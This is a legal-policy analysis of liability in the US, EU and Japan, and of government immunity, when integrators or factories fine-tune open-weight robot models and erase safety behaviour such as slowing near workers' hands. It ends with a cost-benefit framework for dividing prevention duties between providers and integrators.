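Substantial participation requires more than releasing a file. Under the Restatement's comments, technical advice about a component is not enough by itself, but helping to redesign the finished product around the component can be. A provider that answers questions in an online forum is probably safe from liability, but one that sends an engineer to choose the factory's recordings and decide which layers to retrain is much closer to it, even though this help might make the arm safer. In its apple-picking project, NVIDIA also did the fine-tuning, so it could not have claimed to be only a component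 supplier.

### Whom does the provider have to warn?

A supplier often cannot reach the people who will work beside the finished machine. Under the sophisticated intermediary doctrine, it may be able to rely on a knowledgeable buyer to warn them. California's Supreme Court set out a version of the rule in Webb v. Special Electric (2016), an asbestos case. The supplier must either warn the buyer adequately or sell to a buyer that it knows is aware, or should be aware, of the specific danger. It must also reasonably rely on the buyer to warn the people at risk.

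An integrator knows that a robot arm can crush a hand, but may not know the specific danger that fine-tuning on 200 harmless recordings can remove a model's caution. A provider that explains this in its model card has a good defence, but one that doesn't would have to argue that every competent integrator has read the research on fine-tuning. Anonymous downloads also make reliance harder to prove, because the provider doesn't know whether the user is a robotics firm. Noetra could provide more evidence if it keeps a register of its users.

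New York has extended the duty to warn to cover some dangers from other companies' products. In *In re Eighth Judicial Dist. Asbestos Litigation*, a jury found Crane, a valve maker, 4% responsible for a man's injuries. Crane argued that it only made a component and had no duty to warn about asbestos in products it hadn't supplied. New York's highest court upheld the verdict in 2016, holding that a manufacturer must warn of a known danger from using its product with another company's if that combination is foreseeable and its own product needs the other to work as intended.

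A robot model is useless without an arm, and usually without fine-tuning, so an injured worker could argue that the provider had a duty to warn about what fine-tuning does. This argument would extend the rule, because the recordings a factory uses for fine-tuning aren't a product that somebody sold.

Later reports of defects can also create a duty to warn. The State Bar of Michigan's *Hoeker v. Arba Int'l, LLC* (2026) summarizes an appeal over an electric bicycle whose front fork had buckled. The court let the rider's claim proceed because the importer had received earlier complaints about damaged forks, and a jury could ask whether it had then taken reasonable care to warn. Similarly, if three factories tell a model provider that their fine-tuned robot arms no longer slow down near people's hands, the provider should tell the other factories using the model. However, such a duty might discourage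 providers from collecting these reports.

### When the customer changes the machine

The provider's strongest US defence is that someone else altered its product. In Robinson v. Reed-Prentice, an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine to suit its way of working. A 17-year-old operator then caught his hand in the machine. New York's highest court ruled in 1980 that a maker is not liable, under negligence or strict liability, when a later modification substantially alters the product and causes the injury. The court applied this rule even though the maker had reason to know about the hole.

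Fine-tuning looks like a clear case of alteration, but the same court recognised an exception in Lopez v. Precision Papers (1986), which concerned a forklift with a removable overhead guard. Under that exception, a maker can still be liable if it purposely built the product to work without the safety feature. A provider that publishes a fine-tuning command with its weights has done more than tolerate changes. The provider would answer that it invited factories to train the arm for new jobs, not to remove its safety tuning. No court has had to decide between these positions.

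New York's highest court held in Liriano v. Hobart (1998) that a failure-to-warn claim can survive even when an alteration to the product defeats a claim about its design. A 17-year-old grocery worker had injured his hand in a meat grinder after his employer removed the guard, and the grinder carried no warning against using it without one. Hobart, the manufacturer, had learned that many customers removed the guard. A jury assigned 5% of the responsibility to Hobart and 95% to the employer, and a second jury later assigned a third of the responsibility to the worker.

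Liriano is probably the injured worker's best precedent against a provider that gave no warning. Researchers have published many warnings about fine-tuning since 2023, and a provider could repeat them in a sentence. The worker would still have to show that a warning would have changed the outcome. An integrator that ignored NVIDIA's advice to test further, for example, would probably have ignored the provider's warning too.

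The provider could cite Jones to argue that a moving arm is an obvious danger. It is, but nobody can see that the arm has lost a learned behavior. If a worker had watched it slow down near hands for six months, and somebody then loaded new weights overnight, the worker would still have good reason to expect it to slow down.

### How weights differ from valves and gates

These doctrines depend on people being able to see what changed. The employer in Robinson knew it had cut a hole, and an investigator could see the hole. An integrator can't tell from a fine-tuned model's parameters that the arm now operates less safely. It is much harder to argue that a customer deliberately defeated a safeguard when the customer didn't know it had altered one.

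An expert can also take a valve out of a wrecked machine and test it, whereas the bin-picking cell contains only the altered model. Investigators can download the original if someone has kept a copy, but they can't use it as a baseline if it can't drive the factory's arm.

It isn't settled that weights are a product. According to *Software Liability* (2022), a commentary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, US courts had largely refused to treat software as a product, and Holbrook may be an outlier. The defence lawyer Alexander thinks Holbrook was the first decision to recognise software as a product under state product liability law. The program in that case ran one assembly line, which was clearly a product. Weights released as a free file that thousands of companies can download are further from what the judge considered.

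Courts have since begun to consider AI directly. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies where they concerned the design of its app rather than the ideas it expressed. The National Law Review's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) describes competing views on whether liability standards should apply to AI tools, along with federal bills that would hold developers liable for some outputs. Claimants injured by a robot would have one advantage over those suing a chatbot company, because a physical movement is hard to defend as speech.

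### The new European rules

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), software is a product, and its maker is liable for defects without proof of fault. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products put on the market or into use after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May 2026. In a country that misses the deadline, a worker generally can't sue a private company under the directive itself, though judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

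A robot cell that was already running stays under the 1985 directive. But if a factory loads new weights in 2027 and the change is a substantial modification, the cell counts as a new product and the new rules apply from then on.

The explanatory recitals in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the pre-publication text of the same law, count AI systems as software but exclude information and "the mere source code of software". Published weights fall between these categories. They look like a data file on a server, but they determine how the robot's arm moves once a computer runs them, so a court would probably treat them as software.

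The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Under the recitals, supply by a non-profit organisation is presumed non-commercial unless the facts show otherwise. Charging a price makes the supply commercial, and so does collecting personal data for purposes other than security, compatibility or interoperability. Supply can still be commercial when the product is free or publicly funded, because the recitals count products made for a publicly funded service as having an economic character.

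INSAIT, as a research institute, could therefore have a good claim to the exemption for SPEAR-1. Noetra's claim would be weaker, because it is a company and plans to limit its release to Japan. If Noetra's model reached Europe inside a Japanese robot, an injured worker could seek compensation from the robot's European importer without having to sue in Japan.

The exemption doesn't reduce the worker's compensation, because it moves the liability to the integrator. A manufacturer that builds exempt software into a product it sells is liable for defects in the software as well as in its own work, but the software's developer is not. The integrator then has nobody to recover the compensation from, and should consider this when comparing a free model with a paid one.

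A provider outside the exemption can be liable as the maker of a defective component, alongside the integrator. It has two good defences in the bin-picking case. It can show that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the model, or that it came from the design of the finished cell. A clause offering the weights "as is" would not protect the provider, because nobody can exclude this liability towards an injured person by contract.

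### Who is liable when the factory retrains later?

The directive uses the test for substantial modification from product-safety law. For a robot cell, that test is the four conditions in the Machinery Regulation. A factory that meets them is liable as a manufacturer, even if it built or changed the cell only for its own use. It can avoid liability by proving that the defect is in a part its change didn't affect.

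If the change falls short of the test, the factory isn't liable under the directive. The integrator can then argue that the defect arose after it sold the cell. If a minor modification removed the arm's safety behavior, the injured worker might have no manufacturer to claim from and have to rely on national negligence law and accident insurance.

An integrator that authorised the fine-tuning may have to pay for harm the new weights cause. The directive treats software changes that a manufacturer authorises or consents to as within the manufacturer's control, so the manufacturer can't use the defence that the defect arose later. Allowing new weights within set limits therefore makes the integrator's position clearer under machinery law but can expose it to this liability. Making fine-tuning technically possible, or failing to forbid it, doesn't count as consent.

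A similar rule makes a manufacturer liable for failing to provide safety updates that it can still supply. The publisher of open weights can post a corrected version but can't install it on users' robots. It is unclear whether posting alone counts as control.

### Proving the defect in Europe

European claimants will have help that Jones and Holbrook's husband lacked. A worker with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the integrator to disclose its speed measurements, scanner settings and training recordings. The court presumes that the product was defective if the integrator doesn't comply, or if the cell broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. A scanner field 80 centimetres too short may well have broken such a rule.

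If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the worker only has to show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the injury. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity, and the worker doesn't have to explain how the model works. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance with recordings of the released and tuned arms behaving alike.

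A liable manufacturer owes the worker the same amount even if another company's mistake contributed to the injury. The worker's own fault can reduce that amount, although foreseeable lapses of concentration don't excuse an unsafe machine. The directive covers injury but not damage to property used only for work, so the factory would have to rely on its contracts to recover the cost of a broken gripper.

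National accident insurance still applies. Germany, for example, generally bars workers from suing their employer over an accident unless the employer caused it deliberately. It is unclear how this bar affects the new liability of a factory that counts as a manufacturer.

### Japan: a robot is a product, but weights are not

Japan's Product Liability Act also imposes liability without fault, but only for movable things that someone has made or processed. In April 2026 the industry ministry (METI) published its *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability*, which applies existing law to hypothetical AI accidents because there are so few precedents. According to the full Japanese text, software alone falls outside the Act, but a product can be defective because of software built into it.

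The worker in the bin-picking cell could therefore claim against the integrator, and perhaps the robot maker, but not against a provider that had published only weights. The Act gives component makers a defence if their part was defective solely because they followed design instructions from the maker of the finished product, provided they weren't negligent. A provider of weights doesn't need this defence because it hasn't supplied a component in the Act's sense, but it would if it sold a controller with the model already installed.

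The Act also makes a maker liable only if it has handed the product over to someone. It therefore doesn't cover a factory that fine-tunes a robot for its own use, whereas European law does. Japanese workers can still sue their employer, however. An employer must provide suitable equipment, staff and safety training, and if it doesn't, it can owe damages beyond what accident insurance covers.

METI's closest example to the bin-picking cell is a self-driving warehouse robot that hits a worker. The ministry's expert group varied the facts:

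| Cause of the collision | Likely result in METI's view |
|---|---|
| A software bug disabled the protective stop in certain conditions | The maker pays, because the robot had a design defect |
| The warehouse didn't clean the sensors as the maker had instructed | The employer may have to pay; the robot was probably not defective if it could also detect and report the fault |
| The robot's AI failed to recognise a worker with an unusual outline who suddenly came close, and the stop worked but had too little time | Probably no defect; the employer may have to pay if it should have paused the robot |

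The last case closely resembles the loss of safety tuning. The robot's AI was meant to slow the robot early when it recognised people, in addition to a conventional stop. METI considers an occasional failure to recognise someone unlikely to count as a defect, because no developer can guarantee perfect recognition and the conventional stop is a backup. The same reasoning would favour the integrator of the bin-picking cell.

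The integrator shouldn't rely on METI's hypothetical case, though. The maker in that case had told the warehouse about the AI's weakness, and its stop met the relevant standard. Here, the integrator itself weakened the model, didn't notice, and set its stop for a slower arm. METI also asks whether a developer tested its AI in conditions close to real use, and counting parts per hour isn't such a test.

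The group would judge whether such a robot is defective by comparing accident rates before and after its introduction, and by asking whether a human forklift driver could have avoided the same collision. It gives most weight to whether a reasonable alternative design existed. Courts should respect a design that the maker and the customer agreed on after a risk assessment, and should not fault it in hindsight for lacking much more expensive equipment. A factory that refused to pay for a second scanner might therefore bear more of the blame than the integrator that offered one.

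The group could not agree about software that changes after delivery. Some members would count a fault from a later update only if the robot already had a problem on delivery that made an update necessary. Others would count any fault that arises up to the maker's last update, at least for products that both sides expected the maker to update. If the integrator loads new weights a year after the sale, the worker's claim under the Act may depend on which view a court adopts, though the worker could still sue for negligence under either.

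A claim against the provider would also have to be for negligence. The worker would need to show that the provider could have foreseen the injury and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. METI excluded from the guidance both open-source AI and cases in which the developer, provider and user are three separate parties, so the guidance doesn't cover the arrangement that METI is paying Noetra to create through FRONTia. Even where it applies, the guidance doesn't bind the courts.

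### Who is likely to pay

The table leaves aside any immunity that protects public bodies. In every row, accident insurance normally pays the worker first.

| Place and who fine-tuned | Likely to pay beyond insurance | Provider of free weights | Not yet decided in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, integrator | The integrator | Unlikely to pay, except for a missing warning | Whether published weights are a product, and whether fine-tuning is a substantial alteration |
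| United States, factory | Possibly nobody | The same, though the worker has few other targets | Whether a model released for fine-tuning falls under the Lopez exception |
| European Union, integrator before sale | The integrator | Exempt if the release was non-commercial; otherwise has good defences | Whether weights alone are software, and when a state-backed release is commercial |
| European Union, factory after sale | The factory if the change was substantial and national law allows the claim; the integrator if it authorised the change | The same | Whether permission to fine-tune within limits makes the integrator liable for the new weights |
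| Japan, integrator | The integrator, and the employer if it neglected safety | Only if negligent | Whether lost caution is a defect, and whether later updates count |
| Japan, factory | The employer, if it neglected safety | Only if negligent | Whether a provider of open weights owes the worker any duty of care |

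## Can the state itself be held liable?

An injured worker can sometimes win compensation from a government that released a robot model, but probably not for the decision to release it. In the United States and Japan, the worker would usually have to show that officials were careless in a particular task, such as a required safety test. No court appears to have decided such a claim over an AI model. The closest precedents concern other things that governments supply to the public, such as lighthouses and flight charts.

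Sovereign immunity is the rule that nobody can sue a state without its consent. Many governments have partly consented by statute, so a claim usually depends on the statute's exceptions.

### The American waiver and its main exception

Suppose a US federal agency had released the model in the bin-picking cell. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the United States when a federal employee's negligence on the job injures them, if a private person would be liable in the same situation. A judge decides the case without a jury and can't award punitive damages.

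The Act doesn't allow strict liability, as the dissenting judge accepted in the Tenth Circuit's *Baird v. United States of America* (1981). The worker therefore can't win just by showing that the model was defective, and has to identify a careless employee. The Act also doesn't cover contractors' negligence, so if a company trained the model for the agency, the worker generally has to sue the company for its mistakes.

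The most important exception protects "discretionary functions". The U.S. Supreme Court set out the two-step test for it in *Berkovitz by Berkovitz v. U.S.* (1988). Kevan Berkovitz was two months old when he swallowed a dose of polio vaccine in 1979. He contracted polio, which left him almost completely paralysed, and his family sued the government over its decisions to license the vaccine and release the batch.

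A court first asks whether the employee had a choice. If a statute, regulation or agency policy prescribes a specific course of action, there is no discretion to protect. If the employee had a choice, the court asks whether that choice was a judgement of public policy, such as how to balance safety against cost. If so, the government is immune, even if the employee abused that discretion.

The government failed to get the family's case dismissed. Regulations required officials to receive the manufacturer's test data before licensing a vaccine, and the family alleged that officials had licensed this one without it. The family also alleged that officials had knowingly released a batch that failed the safety standards, despite a policy of stopping every such batch. The U.S. Supreme Court contrasted this with an earlier case, Varig Airlines, in which aviation officials had only spot-checked aircraft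 for compliance. The government was immune in that case because the officials had chosen how to use limited staff.

### Releasing the weights and skipping a promised test

A decision to publish weights would almost certainly pass both steps and be immune. No law requires or forbids publication, and the agency has to weigh the benefit to manufacturers against the risk of accidents and misuse. The Supreme Court added in United States v. Gaubert (1991) that a decision only has to be open to policy analysis, so an agency could be immune even if it never considered fine-tuning.

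The exception doesn't apply, however, when an employee breaks a specific, binding instruction, such as by skipping a required test. Suppose the agency's binding procedure requires staff to test the arm with a dummy hand, fine-tune a copy of the model on a picking job and repeat the test. If the tuned arm fails to slow in more than five of 100 trials, staff must withhold the weights. An employee who uploads the weights without running the second test has broken that procedure.

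| What the agency did | Is it probably immune? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Published the weights | Yes | It weighed public benefits and risks |
| Decided not to test fine-tuned copies | Yes | It chose how to use its staff and money |
| Required a test, then skipped it | No | The employee had no choice |
| Ran the test but wrongly passed the model | Unclear | Depends on whether the pass involved a policy judgement or only fixed scientific criteria |
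| Promised "thorough testing" in a press release, then did little | Probably | The promise didn't prescribe a specific test |

The worker would still have to prove that the skipped test led to the injury. In the bin-picking cell, the released model slowed for hands, so it would have passed the first test. Only the test on a fine-tuned copy could have revealed the problem. If the procedure required staff to withhold a model that failed, the link to the injury is fairly direct. If it only required them to publish the result, the worker must also show that the integrator would have acted on it.

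The two-step test gives agencies a reason to write vague safety policies. "Staff must test every release" creates more legal risk than "staff should consider appropriate testing", although it protects workers better. The exception may become narrower. In a case about FBI agents who raided the wrong house, two justices suggested that some employee choices fall outside it because they aren't the kind of policy judgement it was meant to protect. The Congressional Research Service's *Martin v. United States* (2025) explains that the full Court left the lower court to decide whether the exception covered the raid.

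### The lighthouse that went dark

In October 1951 the tug Navajo ran aground on Chandeleur Island, near the mouth of the Mississippi, and seawater caused $62,659.70 of damage to the fertiliser on its barge. The companies blamed the Coast Guard, whose lighthouse was dark. They alleged that an officer had failed to examine the outdoor wiring properly on 7 September and that nobody had checked the light since.

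In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected the government's argument that it couldn't be liable for work that private people don't do. They compared the Coast Guard to a good Samaritan, who doesn't have to warn others of a danger but must take care once people rely on the warning. The Coast Guard didn't have to run the lighthouse, but once it did, it had to take care to keep the light working, to notice if it failed, and to repair it or warn ships.

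A government that publishes a robot model is a volunteer in the same sense. But in the lighthouse case, the government conceded that the exception for discretionary functions wasn't at issue, so the decision does little to help a worker get past that exception.

The Coast Guard also controlled its lamp, whereas a provider can't inspect or repair weights on a factory's computer. The duty to warn applies more easily. If several factories report that their tuned arms no longer slow down near hands, the provider can post a notice and write to registered users.

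Reliance would be hard to prove in the bin-picking cell. Ships' crews look for a lighthouse, but the integrator never checked whether the arm slowed for hands and may not have known that it was supposed to. It would have a stronger claim if the model card had described this behaviour and the integrator had planned the cell around it. Even then, the case would differ from the lighthouse one because the integrator changed the weights itself, whereas the tug's crew had not altered the lamp.

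### Wrong charts and incomplete charts

Government flight charts are closer to a model card, because pilots use them to make their own decisions. In November 1968 a small plane in Wisconsin hit a wire supporting a 1,720-foot television tower while flying through rain, snow and low cloud. The government's chart placed the tower south of a railway line, but the tower was actually north of it. The pilot was flying south, and so could reasonably expect to see the tracks before reaching the tower.

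In *Reminga v. U.S.* (1980), the Sixth Circuit ruled for the widows of two passengers. No law required the aviation agency to have charts published, but once it did and pilots relied on them, it had to take care that they were accurate. The court rejected the widows' other claims, including one that regulators should have required lights or markings on the wires.

The pilot may have used a private publisher's map instead, and the trial judge found that this map had copied the government's mistake. The Sixth Circuit didn't need to rule on that point. The point would matter for robot models, because many integrators will download a private company's version of a public model, which may copy claims from the original model card.

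The pilot in Baird lost because his chart was incomplete rather than wrong. It labeled a Kansas airfield "2230-L-28", meaning an elevation of 2,230 feet above sea level, lights all night and a longest runway of about 2,800 feet. He assumed that the lights marked the longest runway, but they marked only 2,176 feet of a shorter one. The plane ran off the end and two passengers died.

The Tenth Circuit held that the government was immune because the chart followed its specifications exactly and officials had discretion over how much detail to include. More detail might have made the chart too cluttered to read. The dissenting judge thought the government couldn't have discretion to create a hazard it could easily have warned about.

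The wording of a specification can also decide a case, as in *Allnutt v. United States* (1980), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri. A pilot flying about 100 feet above a river hit a power line that the chart didn't show. The judge held that mapmakers had no discretion to depart from their specifications, but he found the specifications ambiguous. He accepted the officials' view that the chart had to show a power line only if it was at least 200 feet high or useful as a landmark, and this line was neither.

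A public provider's model card could contain similar faults. If it said the arm slowed in 98 of 100 trials when it slowed in only 68, the mistake would be like misplacing the tower. A card with the correct figure but no results from fine-tuned copies would be more like the chart in Baird. If the agency's own rules clearly required those results and staff left them out, the reasoning in Allnutt would help the worker.

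However, a pilot uses a chart as printed, while an integrator changes the model. The chart cases therefore support a claim over a false test result much better than a claim over how the robot arm behaved after the integrator trained the model on 200 new demonstrations.

Private companies that reuse government work can face stricter rules than the government itself. In Brocklesby v. United States (1985), a federal appeals court upheld strict liability for a private chart publisher, even though the fault lay in the government landing procedure its chart depicted. An integrator that sells a robot cell containing a public model is in a similar position.

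### Companies that build models for the government

A company that builds what the government ordered can sometimes share its protection. In Boyle v. United Technologies (1988), a Marine helicopter pilot had drowned after a crash, and his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward. The government's contract required it to open outward. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a maker of military equipment isn't liable under state law for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

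- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The maker warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't.

The defence doesn't cover choices that the government left to the company. In Boyle, the court gave the example of an air conditioner for which the government specifies the cooling capacity but not the construction. The maker can provide that capacity and still include a safety feature that state law requires, so the defence doesn't protect it if it leaves the feature out.

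The U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026), a case about a suicide bombing at an American base in Afghanistan. Winston Hencely, a soldier injured in the attack, sued the contractor Fluor for failing to supervise the bomber, who worked on the base. The justices held, six to three, that federal law didn't block the claim, because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the alleged negligence.

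A contract that sets benchmark scores for a robot model but has no terms about people near the arm resembles the order for the air conditioner, because the developer could meet the scores and still test how the arm behaves near a hand. If the agency had instead ordered the developer to remove the slowing behaviour because it reduced output, the developer would have a better defence, provided it had warned the agency of the danger. That defence might still fail, because Boyle concerned military equipment and lower courts have disagreed about whether the defence extends to civilian products.

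### Japan: the state, NEDO or Noetra?

Japan accepts liability for some official wrongs under the *State Redress Act* (1947; Japanese Law Translation). Article 1 requires the state or another public entity to pay compensation when a public employee exercising public authority unlawfully harms someone, intentionally or negligently. Article 2 also requires it to pay for harm caused by a defect in a road, river or other "public structure". Japanese courts don't require negligence under Article 2, so an injured worker would find it easier to claim under that article.

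Article 2 is hard to apply to model weights because courts and scholars generally understand public structures as physical things. NEDO compares its planned model to social infrastructure, but weights aren't physical. A public testing centre that supplied a complete robot would fit the article better. If someone else also caused the defect, the second paragraph of Article 2 would let the public body recover money from them after paying the worker (Japanese Law Translation).

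Under Article 1, the worker would have to show that releasing a model is an exercise of public authority. Japanese courts interpret the phrase broadly and have applied it to teaching in public schools, but it excludes ordinary commercial dealings. FRONTia falls somewhere in between, because officials are pursuing an industrial policy through a contract with a private company.

METI funds the project but doesn't train or publish the model. A worker could argue that officials negligently approved a dangerous release, or that the government failed to regulate fine-tuned robots. Claims over a failure to regulate have succeeded after serious, well-documented harm. In the 1970s several district courts held the government liable, along with drug companies, for a medicine that caused nerve damage. In 2014 Japan's Supreme Court held the state liable for taking too long to require ventilation in asbestos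 factories. A claim over a first accident with a new kind of robot would be much weaker.

NEDO is legally separate from the state, and owning the intellectual property doesn't make it liable for every use of the model. Under Japan's Civil Code, a customer normally isn't liable for harm an independent contractor causes, unless the customer was negligent in its order or instructions. If a court applied that rule or a similar one to NEDO, the worker would have to focus on what NEDO told Noetra to do. NEDO's call for proposals required bidders to be able to carry out the measures NEDO considered necessary under the contract, so NEDO would struggle to argue that it couldn't have demanded a safety test.

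**Noetra.** As the developer, Noetra is the most natural of the three to sue, and the worker could bring an ordinary negligence claim. Japanese courts have sometimes treated a private organisation's staff as public employees. For example, when a prefecture placed children in a private care home, the prefecture was liable and the home wasn't. Noetra probably couldn't avoid liability this way, because developing a model under contract is much less like exercising official power over someone than running that home was.

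In practice, the worker would probably bring claims against the integrator and the employer first. If the worker then brought one against Noetra, Noetra's lawyers would have good reason to point to NEDO's targets and reviews.

### When is a free public model commercial in Europe?

The EU's new product liability rules have no general exception for public bodies. A state institute can still use the exemption for open-source software if it supplied the model outside a commercial activity. In Veedfald (2001), the European Court of Justice considered a similar question under the older rules. A Danish public hospital had prepared a donor kidney with a defective fluid made at another public hospital, and the kidney became unusable. The authority that ran the hospitals argued that it had no economic purpose because taxpayers paid for the treatment. The court held that public funding didn't make the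 work non-commercial.

The case suggests that a public body can't avoid liability just because it charges nothing. But the hospital made the fluid for a specific service, which private hospitals also sell. An institute that publishes weights for any researcher to download is further from the market. It would move closer if it also fine-tuned the model for factories or ran a programme to install it in their robots. A release meant mainly to help national manufacturers falls between these cases, and no court has said how to classify it.

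If a country misses the directive's December 2026 deadline, a public provider there could be more exposed to liability than a private one, because a worker can sometimes rely directly on a clear and unconditional EU rule against a state body.

### A foreign state's model

If the injury happens in an American factory and the model came from a foreign government, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 makes that government and its agencies immune in American courts unless an exception applies. NEDO would probably count as an agency of Japan, but Noetra wouldn't, because private companies own it.

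The main exception to a foreign state's immunity covers commercial activity. Courts decide whether an act is commercial by its nature rather than its purpose, so in Republic of Argentina v. Weltover (1992), the Supreme Court held that Argentina had acted commercially when it issued bonds to manage its debts. Private companies such as NVIDIA also publish robot models, which suggests that releasing weights is commercial by nature. The foreign agency would argue that it sold nothing and was promoting research.

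When the commercial act takes place abroad, it must also have a "direct effect" in the United States, meaning an immediate consequence. Here, an American integrator downloaded the model, fine-tuned it and set the scanner's field before anyone was hurt. A court could easily decide that the injury wasn't an immediate consequence of the release.

Another exception covers injuries in the United States, but courts have generally required the careless act to happen there too. The exception also excludes discretionary functions, so a decision in Tokyo to publish the weights would probably be immune on both grounds. The worker could try suing in Japan, where the State Redress Act protects foreigners only if their own country gives Japanese victims similar rights.

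The Federal Tort Claims Act excludes injuries that happen abroad, so it wouldn't cover a worker injured in Japan by an American agency's model. Japanese law allows some injury claims against foreign states in Japanese courts, but only if at least part of the harmful act took place in Japan and the person responsible was there at the time. Publishing a model from Washington wouldn't normally meet those conditions.

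### Should a public provider be immune?

Immunity prevents judges from using damages claims to remake policy decisions that belong to elected governments and their agencies. It also protects research budgets. A public institute earns nothing when a thousand factories download its model, but it could face claims from any of them. It might respond by keeping the weights closed or not building the model at all. Small firms would then have fewer alternatives to commercial models, and outside researchers would have less chance to find faults.

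The argument against immunity is that the public benefits from a release while a few people bear the losses. If METI's push for wide use of the national model leads to more accidents, the government can spread the cost across all taxpayers, but a small integrator might go bankrupt after one serious claim. An injured worker whose employer did the fine-tuning may receive only accident insurance. In the lighthouse case, the U.S. Supreme Court said that Congress had opened the government to lawsuits so that victims wouldn't depend on special laws for compensation.

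Immunity is easiest to justify for the decision to publish the model. It is much harder to justify when staff skip a mandatory test, because a court that enforces the agency's own rule isn't overriding the agency's policy. But limiting liability to skipped tests doesn't help workers when an agency never adopts a test, and it discourages agencies from adopting one.

The American approach had its worst result after fertiliser exploded in the port of Texas City in 1947 and killed more than 500 people. The government had arranged the fertiliser's production for relief programmes abroad. The test case, which Richards reproduces in *Federal Tort Claims Act Reader*, represented about 300 claims worth $200 million. The Supreme Court rejected them in 1953, largely because officials had used their discretion in planning the programme. In 1955 Congress passed a special law to compensate victims.

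## How could the duties be divided?

Courts divide the cost of an injury after it happens, but a licence, contract or regulation can divide the work of prevention beforehand. People who write about fine-tuned models disagree about who should do that work. Some would give most of it to the provider of the released model, some would give most of it to the firm that adapts the model, and others would split it between the two in writing.

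### The provider acts once for everyone

If a provider trains its model to slow the robot near people's hands, every factory that downloads the model starts with that behaviour. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, expect that governments will have to require the original developers to reduce the risks from later changes. These developers are generally well resourced, whereas the firms that modify models are too many and too varied for a single set of rules. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, reportedly hosted more than 900,000 of them, many apparently modified versions of others. A regulator could inspect Noetra far more easily than several hundred integrators.

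Williams and colleagues write mainly about dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks. Among other remedies, they propose that developers limit the changes users can make. This works if users fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, but not once users have the weights. Williams and colleagues also accept that a developer can't foresee every modification and that strict duties could make developers too restrictive.

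Critics of upstream duties often also argue that these duties would deter open release, since providers earn nothing from free weights. The strength of this argument depends on the duty. A provider can budget for a fixed set of tests. If the tests cost ¥200 million, they would take up about 0.05% of FRONTia's budget cap for fiscal 2026, though a university institute might not be able to afford them. Liability for whatever any factory does with the weights has no upper limit and could discourage even a large provider.

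### Only the integrator knows the cell

Jayaraj, who runs hardware engineering at an agricultural robotics company, says that after a customer accepts a robot cell, cameras shift, fixtures move and dirt builds up over weeks. The model may produce the same output as it did in the acceptance test even though the task has drifted from its training examples, and a provider can't see any of these changes.

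*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) makes the same point about AI in general, that nobody can assess a model's safety without considering the system around it and how people use it. In the bin-picking cell, for example, an arm speed that is harmless behind a fence is dangerous beside an open bin.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, applies this reasoning to finance in *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations*. It argues that a securities firm can prevent violations more cheaply than the developer of a generic model because the firm has a compliance team. A large car manufacturer with its own safety department is in a similar position, but a small integrator isn't and may not notice if it weakens the model's safety tuning.

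In an example from Qi and colleagues, a company that fine-tunes a model for a school tutoring app would have to invest as much in safety as the original developer did. Few firms with one robot engineer could meet that standard.

*Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the legal research institute LawAI, says that rules for developers are blunt because developers don't know how people will use a model. It adds that rules for the firms that deploy the model can be more precise, but that those firms may lack the money or the incentive to follow them.

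### Sharing the work in writing

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose "federated compliance". The provider tests the base model in a general setting and publishes the results. The firm that adapts the model then tests the new version where it will be used, with measures suited to that use. If the adapted model fails, investigators can run a copy of the base model under the same conditions. If the copy doesn't fail in the same way, the adaptation probably caused the failure. This comparison works better for a chatbot than for a robot arm, because the base model may be unable to move the arm without adaptation.

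Hacker and Holweg would also change how the EU decides whether a modification is substantial, by combining a computing threshold with "consequence scanning", in which the firm asks what risks its change creates or increases. The bin-picking integrator fell far below the EU's computing threshold, but consequence scanning would have made it ask what the arm might learn from 200 demonstrations without a hand. They recommend ranking these risks with failure mode and effects analysis, an established engineering method that rates each possible failure by its severity, frequency and how easily staff would detect it. Lost caution would rank high because it could cause serious injury and a test that counts parts per hour can't detect it.

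When parties share a duty, each may assume the other has done the test, so a written division of duties helps only if it names one party for each task. Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, lists "liability fragmentation" among the risks that fine-tuning creates, and wants the law to treat development, fine-tuning and deployment as three separate roles.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

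The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should place the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Hirschoff contrasted their approach with the Learned Hand test, under which a court asks whether a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Under their approach, the court would instead ask only which party was in the best position to make that comparison and act on it, and would place the loss on that party.

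For a fine-tuned robot model, the comparison also depends on how much of the provider's work survives. Suppose central safety tuning costs F, and N factories use the model. If the tuning stayed intact, it would reduce the expected harm at each factory by d. If a share r of this benefit survives fine-tuning, central tuning pays when

N · r · d > F

Purely as an illustration, suppose F = ¥200 million, N = 400 and d = ¥1 million. This value of d could represent making an injury that costs ¥20 million five percentage points less likely over the life of the cell.

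| Share that survives (r) | Total benefit of central tuning | Benefit minus cost | Most that restoring the rest is worth per factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | ¥120 million | −¥80 million | ¥700,000 |
| 0.5 | ¥200 million | 0 | ¥500,000 |
| 0.6 | ¥240 million | ¥40 million | ¥400,000 |
| 0.9 | ¥360 million | ¥160 million | ¥100,000 |

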